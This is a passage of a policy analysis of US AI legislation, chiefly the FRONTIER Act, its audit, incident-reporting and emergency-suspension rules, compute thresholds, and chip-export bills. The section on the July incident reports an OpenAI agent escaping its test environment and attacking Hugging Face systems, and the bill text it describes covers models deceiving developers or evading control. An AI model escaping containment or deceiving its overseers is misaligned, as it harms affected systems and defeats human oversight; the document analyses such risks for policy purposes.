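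Trump's version of the argument was that a company can't be expected to "get 50 Approvals". The three frontier laws don't require any approvals, and their requirements overlap considerably. If a developer found a serious incident on 1 March and nobody's life was in danger, it would have until 4 March to tell New York and until 16 March to tell California, and could send both states much the same report on 4 March. The extra cost of complying with a second one of these laws looks small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

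The argument is stronger for other AI laws and smaller companies. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that differing state laws favour big companies, which can afford to comply. A startup selling hiring software might have to satisfy both Colorado's rules, which concern discriminatory effects, and Texas's, which concern intent. It could follow Colorado's stricter rules everywhere, but then Colorado would in effect be setting the rules for Texas. The number of state laws is also growing quickly. The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), which opposes preemption, counted around 100 measures adopted in 38 states in 2025.

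Loyola University Chicago's *Trump's Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws* argues that state laws are the only enforceable protection against AI discrimination, deception and catastrophic misuse. This goes too far for discrimination and deception, because federal civil rights and consumer laws still apply. It is close to right for catastrophic risk, because the system the White House set up in June 2026 for developers to share frontier models with the government before release is voluntary. The state laws are also limited. They mostly make companies disclose what they are doing and don't give a state the power to stop a release.

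### Does preemption stop oversight bills?

Federal AI oversight proposals have failed to pass even when they didn't depend on overriding state laws. Hawley and Blumenthal's licensing framework stalled in 2023, and Romney's S. 5616 expired in January 2025, four months before the House committee wrote the moratorium on state AI laws. Neither proposal set out to preempt state laws. S. 2938, the compulsory testing bill, doesn't rely on preemption either, and it has never had a committee vote.

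Preemption could still have hurt S. 2938 indirectly. Cruz, whose committee has the bill, may not want to advance federal oversight without getting preemption in return. But none of his public statements shows this, and his preference for "light-touch" regulation would explain the delay just as well.

There is much better evidence that the lack of federal oversight stops preemption. Blackburn, Wittman and Schatz all gave it as a reason, and Blackburn's withdrawal brought down the 2025 moratorium. House members tried to solve this in 2026 by putting oversight and preemption in one bill, but some opponents object to preemption on any terms. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas conservative, called it a "non-starter" that June, and unions also rejected the combined bill (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, 2026). Adding preemption to an oversight bill may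 win over the industry's allies, but it also loses some votes the bill might otherwise have had.

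## The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the 2026 House effort to combine federal oversight with preemption. In early June they published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. On 23 July they introduced its rules for frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The bill would require developers to disclose how they handle catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, but they wouldn't need permission to release a model. The largest developers would also have to let licensed outsiders assess their safety work, and the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model in an emergency. At last report, the bill was still waiting for a committee vote, so it counts as stalled.

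### From 269 pages to 74

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) also covered worker training, cybersecurity, research, AI fraud and free speech. Samp, Tobey and colleagues noted in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the sponsors wanted comments before introducing a bill. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is 74 pages long and keeps only the rules for frontier models and a narrower override of state laws.

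| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest tier | over 10^26 operations and over $50 million in revenue the year before | over 10^26 operations, whatever the revenue |
| Who must hire a licensed verifier | developers with over $500 million in revenue the year before | developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
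| Emergency suspension of a model | no | yes |
| Who runs the system | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with $100 million a year for three years | a new Under Secretary of Commerce, with no budget authorised |
| Whistleblower protection | yes | no |
| State laws overridden | laws on how companies develop models | laws on three safety subjects |
| Expiry | three years for the main rules | none |

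Most of these changes make the bill stricter, but the one in the second row loosens it, because far fewer companies would need a licensed verifier. The sponsors also narrowed the definition of an incident. The June draft included any failure of a model's "risk-mitigation measures", so a developer might have had to report that a user had persuaded a model to ignore its safeguards, even if no harm resulted. The FRONTIER Act replaces that trigger with two others: actual catastrophic harm, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely.

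A separate bill from Obernolte would write the standards centre, an existing Commerce Department office, into law. The House Science Committee approved it on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), and lists it as H.R. 9363 (House Science Committee, 2026).

### Two companies and three tiers

A company becomes a "frontier developer" under the bill when it starts training a model that will use more than 10^26 operations. It becomes a "large" one if, over the previous 36 months, it also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion developing AI. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Developers in each tier must also meet the requirements of the tiers below it.

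Alder is an invented startup with rich investors and almost no customers. In the past three years it has earned $20 million in revenue, spent $3 billion on AI and trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Under the June draft it would have had no duties, because its revenue was too low. Under the FRONTIER Act it would have to report serious incidents from the start and, when it released the model, publish a transparency report covering the model's intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments. It wouldn't need a published safety framework, an auditor or an entry in the federal register of developers, because its revenue is too low for a large developer, even though its spending is three times the minimum. If Alder never sold anything, it could stay in the bottom tier indefinitely.

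Bexley is an established technology company with $30 billion in revenue and $14 billion in AI spending over the same period. It is a very large developer, so every duty in the bill applies to it. If it had spent only $8 billion on AI, it would be in the middle tier and wouldn't need a licensed verifier. The June draft would have required one based on revenue alone.

The revenue and spending figures include a company's affiliates, to stop companies from putting their AI work in a small subsidiary. But the bill, presumably through a drafting mistake, defines an affiliate only by control "through an intermediary", so a parent that owns its AI laboratory directly might not count.

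### Frameworks, audits and verifiers

A large developer would have to write, publish and follow a safety framework. In it, the company would describe which capabilities it considers dangerous, how it tests for them, how it protects its model weights, and how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally. The new Under Secretary would have 180 days to set minimum requirements, but the company would choose its own risk thresholds.

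An outside auditor would check every year whether the company had followed its framework. Neither the auditor nor the company could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee couldn't depend on the result. The company would have to publish a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days.

It would also have to register its owners with the Under Secretary and pay a fee before developing or operating a frontier model. Registration is not a licence, because the bill gives the Under Secretary no grounds for refusing a complete registration. The fine for not registering is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, a small sum for a company that has spent a billion dollars on AI.

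A company could pass its audit by following its own framework, even a weak one. A very large developer would therefore have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether its framework and safeguards are good enough. The verifier would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months. Its review would include models that the company uses only internally.

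A model passes the bill's "good enough" test if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a verifier expects $30 billion in benefits from a model and estimates a 2% chance of a $500 billion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes, though many people would not accept that risk. The bill doesn't explain how to put a price on deaths, or how to weigh benefits to customers against risks to everyone else.

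If the verifier recommends changes, the developer has 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on that response. The developer must send the opinion to the Under Secretary, but the bill sets no penalty for rejecting the recommendations. The verifier has more reason to be careful, because it can lose its licence if models it approved prove inadequately protected. However, people could sue it over a catastrophe only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct.

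The system would also start slowly, because the verification duty begins a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first verifier with room for a client. If the licensing rules took the full 180 days and the Under Secretary issued that licence the day the rules came out, Bexley would not need a verifier until about a year and a half after enactment.

### The July incident and the 72-hour rule

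In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and attacked systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. One of the bill's sponsors said when introducing it that month that this was exactly the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

The bill would have required OpenAI to report the escape to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened, if the model was over the compute threshold. "Loss of control" counts as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt and the company was only testing the model. The bill doesn't define the phrase, so a company could argue that an escape it quickly contained doesn't qualify. If an incident put people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement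 agency.

The government's options after receiving the report are limited, because the bill gives the Under Secretary no power to subpoena documents or interview staff. If Bexley reported an incident, the Under Secretary could order a new assessment by Bexley's verifier. Alder has no verifier, so the Under Secretary would depend mainly on Alder's own account.

The incident probably affected the bill's prospects more than its text. The introduced version is time-stamped 22 July, so the drafters had little time to write 16 pages on emergency orders in response. A month later, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was still trying to add rules on containing models and to get a markup in September (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

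### Emergency orders

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model would have to contribute to the incident by helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. An escape that did little damage would have to be reported, but the Secretary couldn't suspend the model unless it presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

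Suppose the Secretary issued a provisional order against Bexley's main model on 1 March. Bexley would normally have had notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. It would have until 11 March to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide, with the burden of proof on the government. The provisional order would expire on 15 April at the latest, and the Secretary would have to issue a final order with a written finding by then to keep the model offline. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.

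Bexley could challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, but until that order was issued, it could bring only a constitutional claim. It could therefore lose its main product for up to six weeks before a judge considered the evidence. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could lead to up to ten years in prison.

The same section would also bar any official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. If the administration again used export controls to force a model off the market, as it did with Anthropic's models in June, the company could sue. But the limit applies only when the government gives such a risk as its reason, so an administration that gave a different one, such as denying China a military advantage, could probably avoid it.

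### Testing the compute threshold

Nearly everything in the bill depends on the threshold of 10^26 operations. (The copy on Trahan's website seems to print this as "10 × 26", or 260 operations, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the intended number.) Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

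The bill counts later training as well as the original run. If a developer used 7 × 10^25 operations on the first run, 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning and another 2 × 10^25 on an update, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 and the update would bring the model under the bill. Without this rule, developers could stay under the threshold by doing more of the training after the first run. The rule could bring in more Claude models if Kaplan's figures leave out later stages of training, but it changes nothing for those models if his figures cover all of it.

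Anthropic would probably still be a frontier developer, because Kaplan wrote "most", not "all". But the bill's duties mainly concern frontier models. Anthropic's published framework, transparency reports and incident reports would have to cover its models above the threshold, but could leave out better models below it. A smaller model trained on a larger one's answers could also stay below the threshold, since the bill doesn't appear to count the larger model's computation. An emergency order against the larger model would cover new models trained this way, but only after the order took effect.

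The problem will probably get worse. At the rate MIRI cited, with the required compute halving every eight months, a model that took 1.5 × 10^26 operations in July 2026 would take about 9.7 × 10^25 by December. The Under Secretary would have to review the threshold every two years but could raise it, not lower it. That limit conflicts with the bill's instructions to set a threshold that includes every model presenting a catastrophic risk and takes "algorithmic" efficiency into account, since efficiency gains are a reason to lower the threshold.

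The June draft gave officials no power to change the threshold, but required yearly recommendations to Congress on updating the definitions. An easy improvement would be to let the Under Secretary raise or lower the threshold. Another would be to cover any developer that spends $1 billion on general-purpose models over three years, however much computation each model takes. The bill already includes a measure of AI spending, but only to sort companies that have crossed the compute threshold.

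### Which state laws would go

For three years, the June draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Roll Call (2026) also reported that a document from Trahan's office listed a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarks among the laws affected.

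The FRONTIER Act's limits on state law have no end date but cover less. States couldn't impose new obligations on AI developers about disclosing catastrophic risks, getting outside audits of how they manage those risks, or reporting incidents. California's training-data and watermark laws would probably survive, since they don't address catastrophic risks. States could also keep general laws, rules for companies that use AI, protections for children, and rules for their own purchases of AI. The sponsors' summary names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets.

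In return, state attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and sue developers for up to $1 million per violation per day, far more than the three state laws allow.

The compute threshold also creates a gap in incident reporting, because the ban on state reporting rules applies to any "AI model", not just frontier models. The bill would apparently stop California from requiring incident reports on a very capable model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, even though the federal government wouldn't require them either. The bill also doesn't link preemption to the federal duties, so the ban on state rules might remain if a court struck down those duties, for example on First Amendment grounds.

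### No date for a vote

The bill began with five cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The House referred it to two committees, including Energy and Commerce, on which Trahan sits. In September, Energy and Commerce chairman Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, declined to set a markup date.

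On 16 September, Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led a letter urging House leaders to act on AI before "true catastrophes occur". Three of the ten signers were Republicans (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026)). The signers wanted votes on bills that committees had already approved and quick committee work on others that were ready. The FRONTIER Act is in the second group.

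Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the 11 bills approved in committee had reached the House floor. Obernolte's bill on the standards centre is probably one of them, since it was approved in June, but the FRONTIER Act can't be, because it was still waiting for a markup. The House did pass an AI-related bill, about data centres' electricity costs, on the day of the letter, the Associated Press reported.

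Senator Maria Cantwell's October framework would give the federal government a role in testing models, while the FRONTIER Act mostly leaves testing to developers and the outsiders they hire. If the House bill ever reached the Senate, that difference would be hard to ignore because Cantwell is a senior member of the Commerce Committee.

### Critics who want more and critics who want less

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought its preemption of state law made it harmful overall (Bullock 2026, in *Congress Should Do Something*). The sponsors answered part of that objection by narrowing the preemption, but they also removed its three-year limit, so states that disliked the federal rules could no longer wait for it to expire.

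Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government should do the first independent safety checks itself, because a private market for them doesn't exist yet. This is a good objection to a bill that delays its strongest check until that market exists. But the government would need staff and money, and the FRONTIER Act authorises neither. The only fees it allows are for registration.

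The office in charge could also be weak because the Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without the Senate confirmation that the department's other under secretaries need, as *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out. The same essay notes that the bill never mentions the standards centre, which already evaluates AI models. The fines may not deter the largest companies. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet*, an essay on the June draft, calculates that a full year of fines for one violation would cost $365 million, only about 1% of annual revenue for a company that earns $30 billion. It suggests a daily fine of $1 million or 0.1% of annual revenue, whichever is higher, which would be $30 million for the same company. The FRONTIER Act kept the $1 million daily maximum for ordinary violations.

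Opponents of regulation have less to object to here than in the licensing proposals. A developer could publish its transparency report on the day it released a model, so the bill would add costs but wouldn't normally delay a release. The emergency power is a more serious concern for companies, because one official could take a product off the market on a preliminary judgement, before any ordinary court review. Narrower preemption is unlikely to win over members who reject any preemption, such as Chip Roy.

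## What was enacted and what only advanced, 2023–2026

None of the bills in the preceding sections has become law. Counting a bill and its reintroduced versions as one, six of the seven that would tighten chip export controls have advanced, but none of the three that would establish oversight of American AI developers has. Congress enacted several smaller measures on both subjects, but most of them give instructions to government departments.

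### Every bill in one table

The last column gives the position on 8 December 2026.

| Measure | Kind | Year | Furthest stage | Recorded vote | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal framework | oversight | 2023 | published outline | none | stalled, never a bill |
| Romney framework, then S. 5616 | oversight | 2024 | introduced | none | stalled, expired January 2025 |
| ENFORCE Act (H.R. 8315) | export | 2024 | House committee approved | 43–3 | advanced, expired January 2025 |
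| Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 8152, then H.R. 2683) | export | 2024, 2025 | House passed | 369–22 | advanced, in Senate committee |
| State-law moratorium | preemption | 2025 | House passed, in the tax bill | 215–214 on the whole bill | advanced, then removed by the Senate 99–1 |
| GAIN AI Act (S. 3150, H.R. 5885) | export | 2025 | Senate passed, in the defense bill | 77–20 on the whole bill | advanced, dropped from the final text |
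| Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447, S. 1705) | export | 2025 | cleared for the 2027 defense bill | 42–0 in committee | advanced |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | oversight | 2025 | introduced | none | stalled |
| Secure and Feasible Exports of Chips Act | export | 2025 | introduced | none | stalled |
| AI OVERWATCH Act (S. 4456 in the Senate) | export | 2025 | cleared for the 2027 defense bill | 42–2 in committee | advanced |
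| MATCH Act (H.R. 8170, S. 4281) | export | 2026 | cleared for the 2027 defense bill | committee approved, count not reported | advanced, may slip to 2027 |
| Great American AI Act, then FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | oversight | 2026 | introduced | none | stalled |

The ENFORCE Act counts as an export bill because it would have amended the export law, although it covered AI models and not chips. The table puts the Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act in one row because the second came out of the first, as Baeza Garcia (2026) explains in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Counting every outline separately would overstate the amount of oversight legislation. Roll Call described the June draft as joining "the growing ranks" of AI frameworks on Capitol Hill.

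The three measures cleared for the 2027 defense bill depend on a compromise between H.R. 8800 and the Senate's version, which is S. 4784 according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. The House Armed Services Committee's page on the bill lists the House documents but no compromise text.

The FRONTIER Act's status is easy to get wrong because Saxena's September article about bills that had cleared committee has a subheading that describes a very similar measure. The day before that article, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, called the chance to act before the midterm elections "essentially shut", although a few senators were still trying.

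### What Congress enacted on exports and China

One free-standing export law passed, the Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act (H.R. 1316). Both chambers approved it without a roll call, and President Trump signed it on 19 August 2025. It requires the Commerce Department to report to Congress every year on applications to export controlled items to blacklisted companies that operate in China or another country under a US arms embargo. A company counts as blacklisted if it is on either the BIS Entity List or the BIS list of military end users. The report must give the applicant, the item, its value, the buyer and the department's decision.

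The reporting duty falls on the Commerce Department because exporters already supply these details when they apply for licenses. The law is also of limited use for tracking AI chips because it only covers buyers on the two blacklists. If BIS licensed the sale of 10,000 H200s to a Chinese internet company on neither list, the department wouldn't have to report it.

The investment limits in the defense law for fiscal year 2026 go further, because they apply to private companies. The law includes the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, which lets the Treasury Department ban some American investments in companies tied to China and other countries of concern. The act covers advanced chips, AI, quantum computing, supercomputing and hypersonic weapons. Investors may have to notify Treasury of deals it doesn't ban. Treasury has 450 days from enactment, until 13 March 2027, to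 write the regulations.

Investors already follow similar rules, which President Biden ordered in 2023 and took effect in January 2025. Under those rules, an American fund can't invest in a Chinese company developing a model that takes more than 10^25 operations to train, and it has to notify Treasury if the model takes more than 10^23. The threshold for the ban is a tenth of the usual one in the oversight bills. An American startup could therefore train a model with 2 × 10^25 operations and stay well below the FRONTIER Act's threshold, but an American fund couldn't invest in a Chinese startup training an identical model. The 2025 law mainly gives the investment rules a basis in statute, so a later president can't simply revoke the whole programme.

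The January 2026 spending law also raised BIS's budget by 23%, to $235 million, after three years at $191 million. The law puts no new duties on chip sellers, but BIS needs staff to investigate smuggling and process licences. The defense bill wouldn't provide this money, because it sets policy and a separate spending law funds the Commerce Department. Congress could therefore pass the Chip Security Act in December and still leave BIS without enough inspectors.

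### What Congress enacted on advanced AI at home

The annual defense laws contain most of the domestic provisions, and their main subject is the Pentagon's own use of AI:

- The law for fiscal year 2024 told the Pentagon to set up a "bug bounty" programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, for the foundation models it was adopting.
- The law for 2025 declared that the use of AI should not weaken human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.
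- The law for 2026 required an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. Senior defense officials are to study AI more capable than today's, including artificial general intelligence, and recommend how the military should adopt it and manage its risks. Their report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027.
- The 2026 law also required a team to develop a common way of assessing the AI models that the department uses, and told the department to remove software from the Chinese developer DeepSeek from its systems.

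The steering committee is the closest Congress has come to legislating on the dangers the oversight bills address, but it has no power over companies. If its members concluded that a new commercial model was likely to escape its developer's control, they could advise the Pentagon not to buy it but couldn't stop the developer from selling it to others.

One provision of the 2026 law affects private developers through their military contracts. It requires the Pentagon to write security standards for the AI systems it buys and add them to its procurement rules. A company that develops or hosts AI for the military would then have to protect it against theft and tampering. Competitors without military contracts would have no such duty, and a contractor could avoid it by giving up the work. The standards cover the security of the system, not whether the model is safe to release. The ban on DeepSeek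 also extends to contractors' work for the Pentagon.

Some senators from both parties want to use procurement more to oversee AI. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill that would have the defense secretary write new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. The bill was only a proposal in October 2026, and its reporting requirements would apply only to companies that sell to the Pentagon.

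Congress has also funded some civilian testing. In March 2024 it provided up to $10 million for the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department office that the Trump administration later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The office tests models by agreement with developers. BIS's budget increase alone was more than four times the Institute's funding.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which passed the House 409–2, is the clearest example of a recent AI law that directly binds private companies, but it doesn't require developers to test or report on frontier models.

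### How the comparison changes with the measure

The size of the gap between chip-export bills and domestic frontier AI oversight bills depends on what counts as progress. The next table leaves out preemption and the smaller measures.

| Measure of progress | Export bills (7) | Oversight bills (3) |
|---|---|---|
| A committee approved it | 5 | 0 |
| One chamber passed it, alone or in a larger bill | 2 | 0 |
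| Leaders cleared it for the 2027 defense bill | 3 | 0 |
| Enacted | 0 | 0 |
| Places a duty on a company today | 0 | 0 |

The gap between support and enactment is widest at the committee stage. A committee vote is evidence of support, but it can make a bill seem closer to becoming law than it is, as the ENFORCE Act's 43–3 vote did.

Passing one chamber does not reliably show how close a bill is to becoming law. The GAIN AI Act passed one chamber before negotiators dropped it in 2025, while the Chip Security Act has passed neither and could be law within weeks. The Remote Access Security Act has the strongest vote in the table but has spent most of a year in a Senate committee.

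The gap nearly disappears in trackers that follow each bill by its number. In August 2026, Steptoe listed the GAIN AI Act, the MATCH Act and the FRONTIER Act as "Introduced". That was correct for the separate bills, but it missed the Senate's passage of the GAIN AI Act inside a defense bill. Steptoe also listed the FIGHT China Act, a bill to limit American investment in Chinese technology, as "Introduced", although Congress had enacted similar limits in the defense law eight months earlier.

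Congress has enacted no bill in either group, so neither kind binds companies yet. Companies do have binding duties, but these come from BIS rules and state laws. Including those in the comparison would make domestic oversight look more extensive than it does from Congress's record alone.

If Trump signed the defense bill on 31 December 2026, exporters might have no new duty under the Chip Security Act until the end of 2027. Rehman points out that the Commerce Department could act before the one-year deadline. The ban on Blackwell sales would probably change even less at first, because it matches current policy.

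### Why ten bills can't support a statistical conclusion

Very few bills become law. The 118th Congress (2023–2024) enacted 274 of roughly 16,000 bills, or about 1.7%. Each chamber numbers its bills in order, and the numbers on Steptoe's list by early August 2026, which included H.R. 9925 and S. 5154, suggest the current Congress has had about 15,000. AI bills seem to become law at a similar rate. Of the 64 in the list's sections on consumer protection and on restrictions for developers, one had become law and two others had passed one chamber.

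If each of the ten bills had a 1.7% chance of enactment, the probability that none would become law is 0.983^10, or about 84%. The zeros in the table would therefore be likely even if Congress had no particular view of AI. These bills probably had better odds than the average bill, since many had sponsors from both parties and some had a committee chair's support, but nobody knows how much better.

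The difference in how many advanced looks more impressive. Six of the ten bills did and four didn't, and all three oversight bills are among the four. If chance alone had decided which four failed to advance, the probability of that would be:

4/10 × 3/9 × 2/8 = 1/30, or about 3%

Researchers often treat a probability below 5% as statistically significant. But the result depends on which bills are in the table, and more than one selection is reasonable. Steptoe also lists the RESTRICT Act, Hawley's ban on AI trade with China, and a House bill to control exports of sensitive technology to China. If no committee has approved these three, adding them to the export side raises the probability to about 12%. Steptoe lists two more bills that would regulate developers, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. If those have had no committee vote either, adding them as well lowers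 the probability to about 4%.

Some bills cover both chip exports and domestic AI oversight. The data-centre moratorium proposed by Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez is meant to force Congress to pass a law on federal review of AI products. It would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable policies.

The main problem with the calculation is that it treats each bill as a separate trial, and a larger sample wouldn't fix that. The House Foreign Affairs Committee gave all five committee approvals in the table, and many of the same members voted each time. The three measures cleared for the defense bill will also pass or fail together, except for any that negotiators remove. If Congress passes the defense bill with all three, a single law will raise the number of export measures enacted from zero out of seven to three out of seven, or 43%.

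## Committees and the defense bill as a route to passage

A chip-export bill normally has to get through one committee in each chamber, because House and Senate rules explicitly assign export controls to a committee. The rules don't mention AI, so a bill about American AI developers can involve subjects assigned to half a dozen committees. Chip-export bills also fit more easily into the annual defense bill. These advantages help explain why more chip-export bills have advanced, but the difference in committees explains less than it might seem to, because the main oversight bills in the Senate also went to a single committee and stalled there.

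### Which committee handles what

The U.S. Senate's *Standing Rules of the Senate* put export controls under the Banking Committee. The House also assigned them to its banking committee until a reform that took effect in January 1975 moved them to Foreign Affairs, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Rules of the House of Representatives*. Chip bills therefore start in a House committee that spends much of its time on China and other rivals, then go to a Senate committee that spends much of its time on banks and housing. This may be part of the reason they move faster in the House.

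AI falls under whichever older subject a bill deals with.

| Subject | House committee | Senate committee |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Foreign Affairs | Banking |
| Interstate commerce, consumer protection | Energy and Commerce | Commerce |
| Technology research, technical standards | Science | Commerce |
| Lawsuits, crime, copyright, antitrust | Judiciary | Judiciary |
| Energy Department research | Energy and Commerce; Science | Energy and Natural Resources |
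| Homeland Security's cybersecurity work | Homeland Security | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs |
| Military AI | Armed Services | Armed Services |

The House is more divided than the Senate, where the Commerce Committee has consumer products, technology policy and standards all to itself.

The chambers also refer bills differently. Since 1975 the Speaker of the House has been able to send one bill to several committees, and since 1995 has normally had to name one as primary. In practice the House Parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, makes these decisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the House*. The Speaker can also give a committee a deadline. In the Senate, a bill normally goes to one committee, and sending it to two usually requires unanimous consent, according to the Service's *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral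 in the Senate*.

The House sent the Remote Access Security Act, the Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act to Foreign Affairs. The Senate sent its versions to Banking. It referred S. 4456, its version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, on the day Jim Banks introduced it (The Lobby News). Each bill therefore needed the cooperation of two committee chairs. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees, so that bill would need the cooperation of at least three chairs, counting Senate Commerce.

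Needing three committee chairs instead of two is a fairly small difference, and it can't explain why the earlier oversight bills failed. Romney's S. 5616 and Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938 each needed approval from only the Commerce Committee to reach the Senate floor. Even the FRONTIER Act has so far been waiting mainly for one chair, Brett Guthrie of Energy and Commerce.

Committee jurisdiction affects how sponsors write their bills. Hawley and Blumenthal both sit on the Judiciary Committee, but their testing bill regulates a product and went to Commerce. Their GUARD Act, which includes criminal penalties, went to Judiciary, which approved it unanimously. A senator who wants a friendly committee therefore has a reason to write an AI bill as criminal or liability law, even if testing before release would prevent more harm. In the House, Obernolte and Trahan probably reduced the number of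 committees that could claim jurisdiction over their bill when they dropped the June draft's sections on workers, fraud and free speech.

### The working group, the task force and a single AI committee

Party leaders tried to coordinate the committees without changing their powers. In 2023 Chuck Schumer formed a Senate working group with the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. That autumn it held nine closed "AI Insight Forums", where senators heard from company executives, researchers, unions and civil rights groups. In its May 2024 road map, the group called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-military AI research and development. It sent its recommendations for legislation to the committees because the four senators could not approve a bill themselves.

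The House set up its own task force in February 2024, with Obernolte as chair and the California Democrat Ted Lieu as co-chair. Its 24 members came from 20 committees, which suggests how many committees had some claim to the subject. Their report that December contained 66 findings and 89 recommendations, and favoured legislating gradually and relying on the agencies that already regulate each industry. The task force couldn't approve bills either, and the 118th Congress had less than three weeks left when the report came out.

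A more ambitious proposal is to give a single committee jurisdiction over AI. Congress did something similar for nuclear energy after the Second World War, creating a joint committee that could send bills to both chambers. When the House ended that arrangement in 1977, it again divided the subject among several committees, including Armed Services, which took military uses, and Foreign Affairs, which took the spread of nuclear technology.

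In June 2002 the House set up a temporary select committee to collect recommendations from existing committees on a bill to create the Department of Homeland Security. It set up another select committee in 2003 and made the Homeland Security Committee permanent in 2005. The permanent committee's formal list of responsibilities did not include the department's cybersecurity work until 2023.

An AI committee would depend on similar concessions from chairs who would lose some of their jurisdiction. Without the power to approve bills, it would resemble the House select committee on China, which investigates and publishes recommendations but can't send legislation to the floor. With that power, it could handle a bill like the FRONTIER Act alone. But moving every AI question there would make little sense, since the members who understand drug approval should probably also handle AI in medicine.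 A committee for frontier models only would be easier to justify, but it would give a single chair the power to stop every oversight bill.

### How an outside measure gets into the defense bill

Sponsors can use the defense bill to get a measure past a slow committee, but usually not past one that opposes it. A measure from another committee normally goes through five steps.

1. **House committee.** A member of House Armed Services who wants to offer an amendment on another committee's subject must first get a letter from that committee, according to The Well News' *The National Defense Authorization Act*. Other chairs also write to say that they won't insist on reviewing the defense bill themselves, and Armed Services prints the letters in its report. If they did insist, the Speaker could send the bill to each of them in turn.
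2. **House floor.** An amendment is supposed to be germane, meaning that it deals with the same subject as the text it would change. The Rules Committee can waive this requirement, and it also decides which of the hundreds of proposed amendments get a vote. The Speaker's party controls the Rules Committee, so an amendment the Speaker opposes rarely reaches the floor.
3. **Senate package.** Senators can usually offer amendments on any subject, unless the Senate has voted to limit debate or agreed otherwise. Time is the bigger obstacle. The bill's managers therefore combine many amendments into one package and ask senators' offices whether anyone objects. A single objection can keep a measure out.
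4. **Negotiation.** The armed services leaders of both chambers write the final text. For an outside measure, they usually ask the chair and the senior minority member of each responsible committee, in both the House and the Senate. Party leaders and the White House can also intervene.
5. **Final votes.** Each chamber votes on the whole text. Formal rules prohibit amendments if a conference committee wrote it. If the leaders negotiated informally, the House still votes under terms that allow no amendments, and any change in the Senate would send the bill back to the House in the last weeks of the year.

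The third step doesn't have to end in a vote. In September 2024 Senator Jack Reed, then the Armed Services chair, filed a package of 93 amendments to the 2025 defense bill. The full Senate never passed its own version, but the leaders based their negotiations with the House on the package and the committee's text. The inclusion of the three chip bills in the Senate's package in July 2026 was therefore very important, even though Democrats had blocked debate on the bill.

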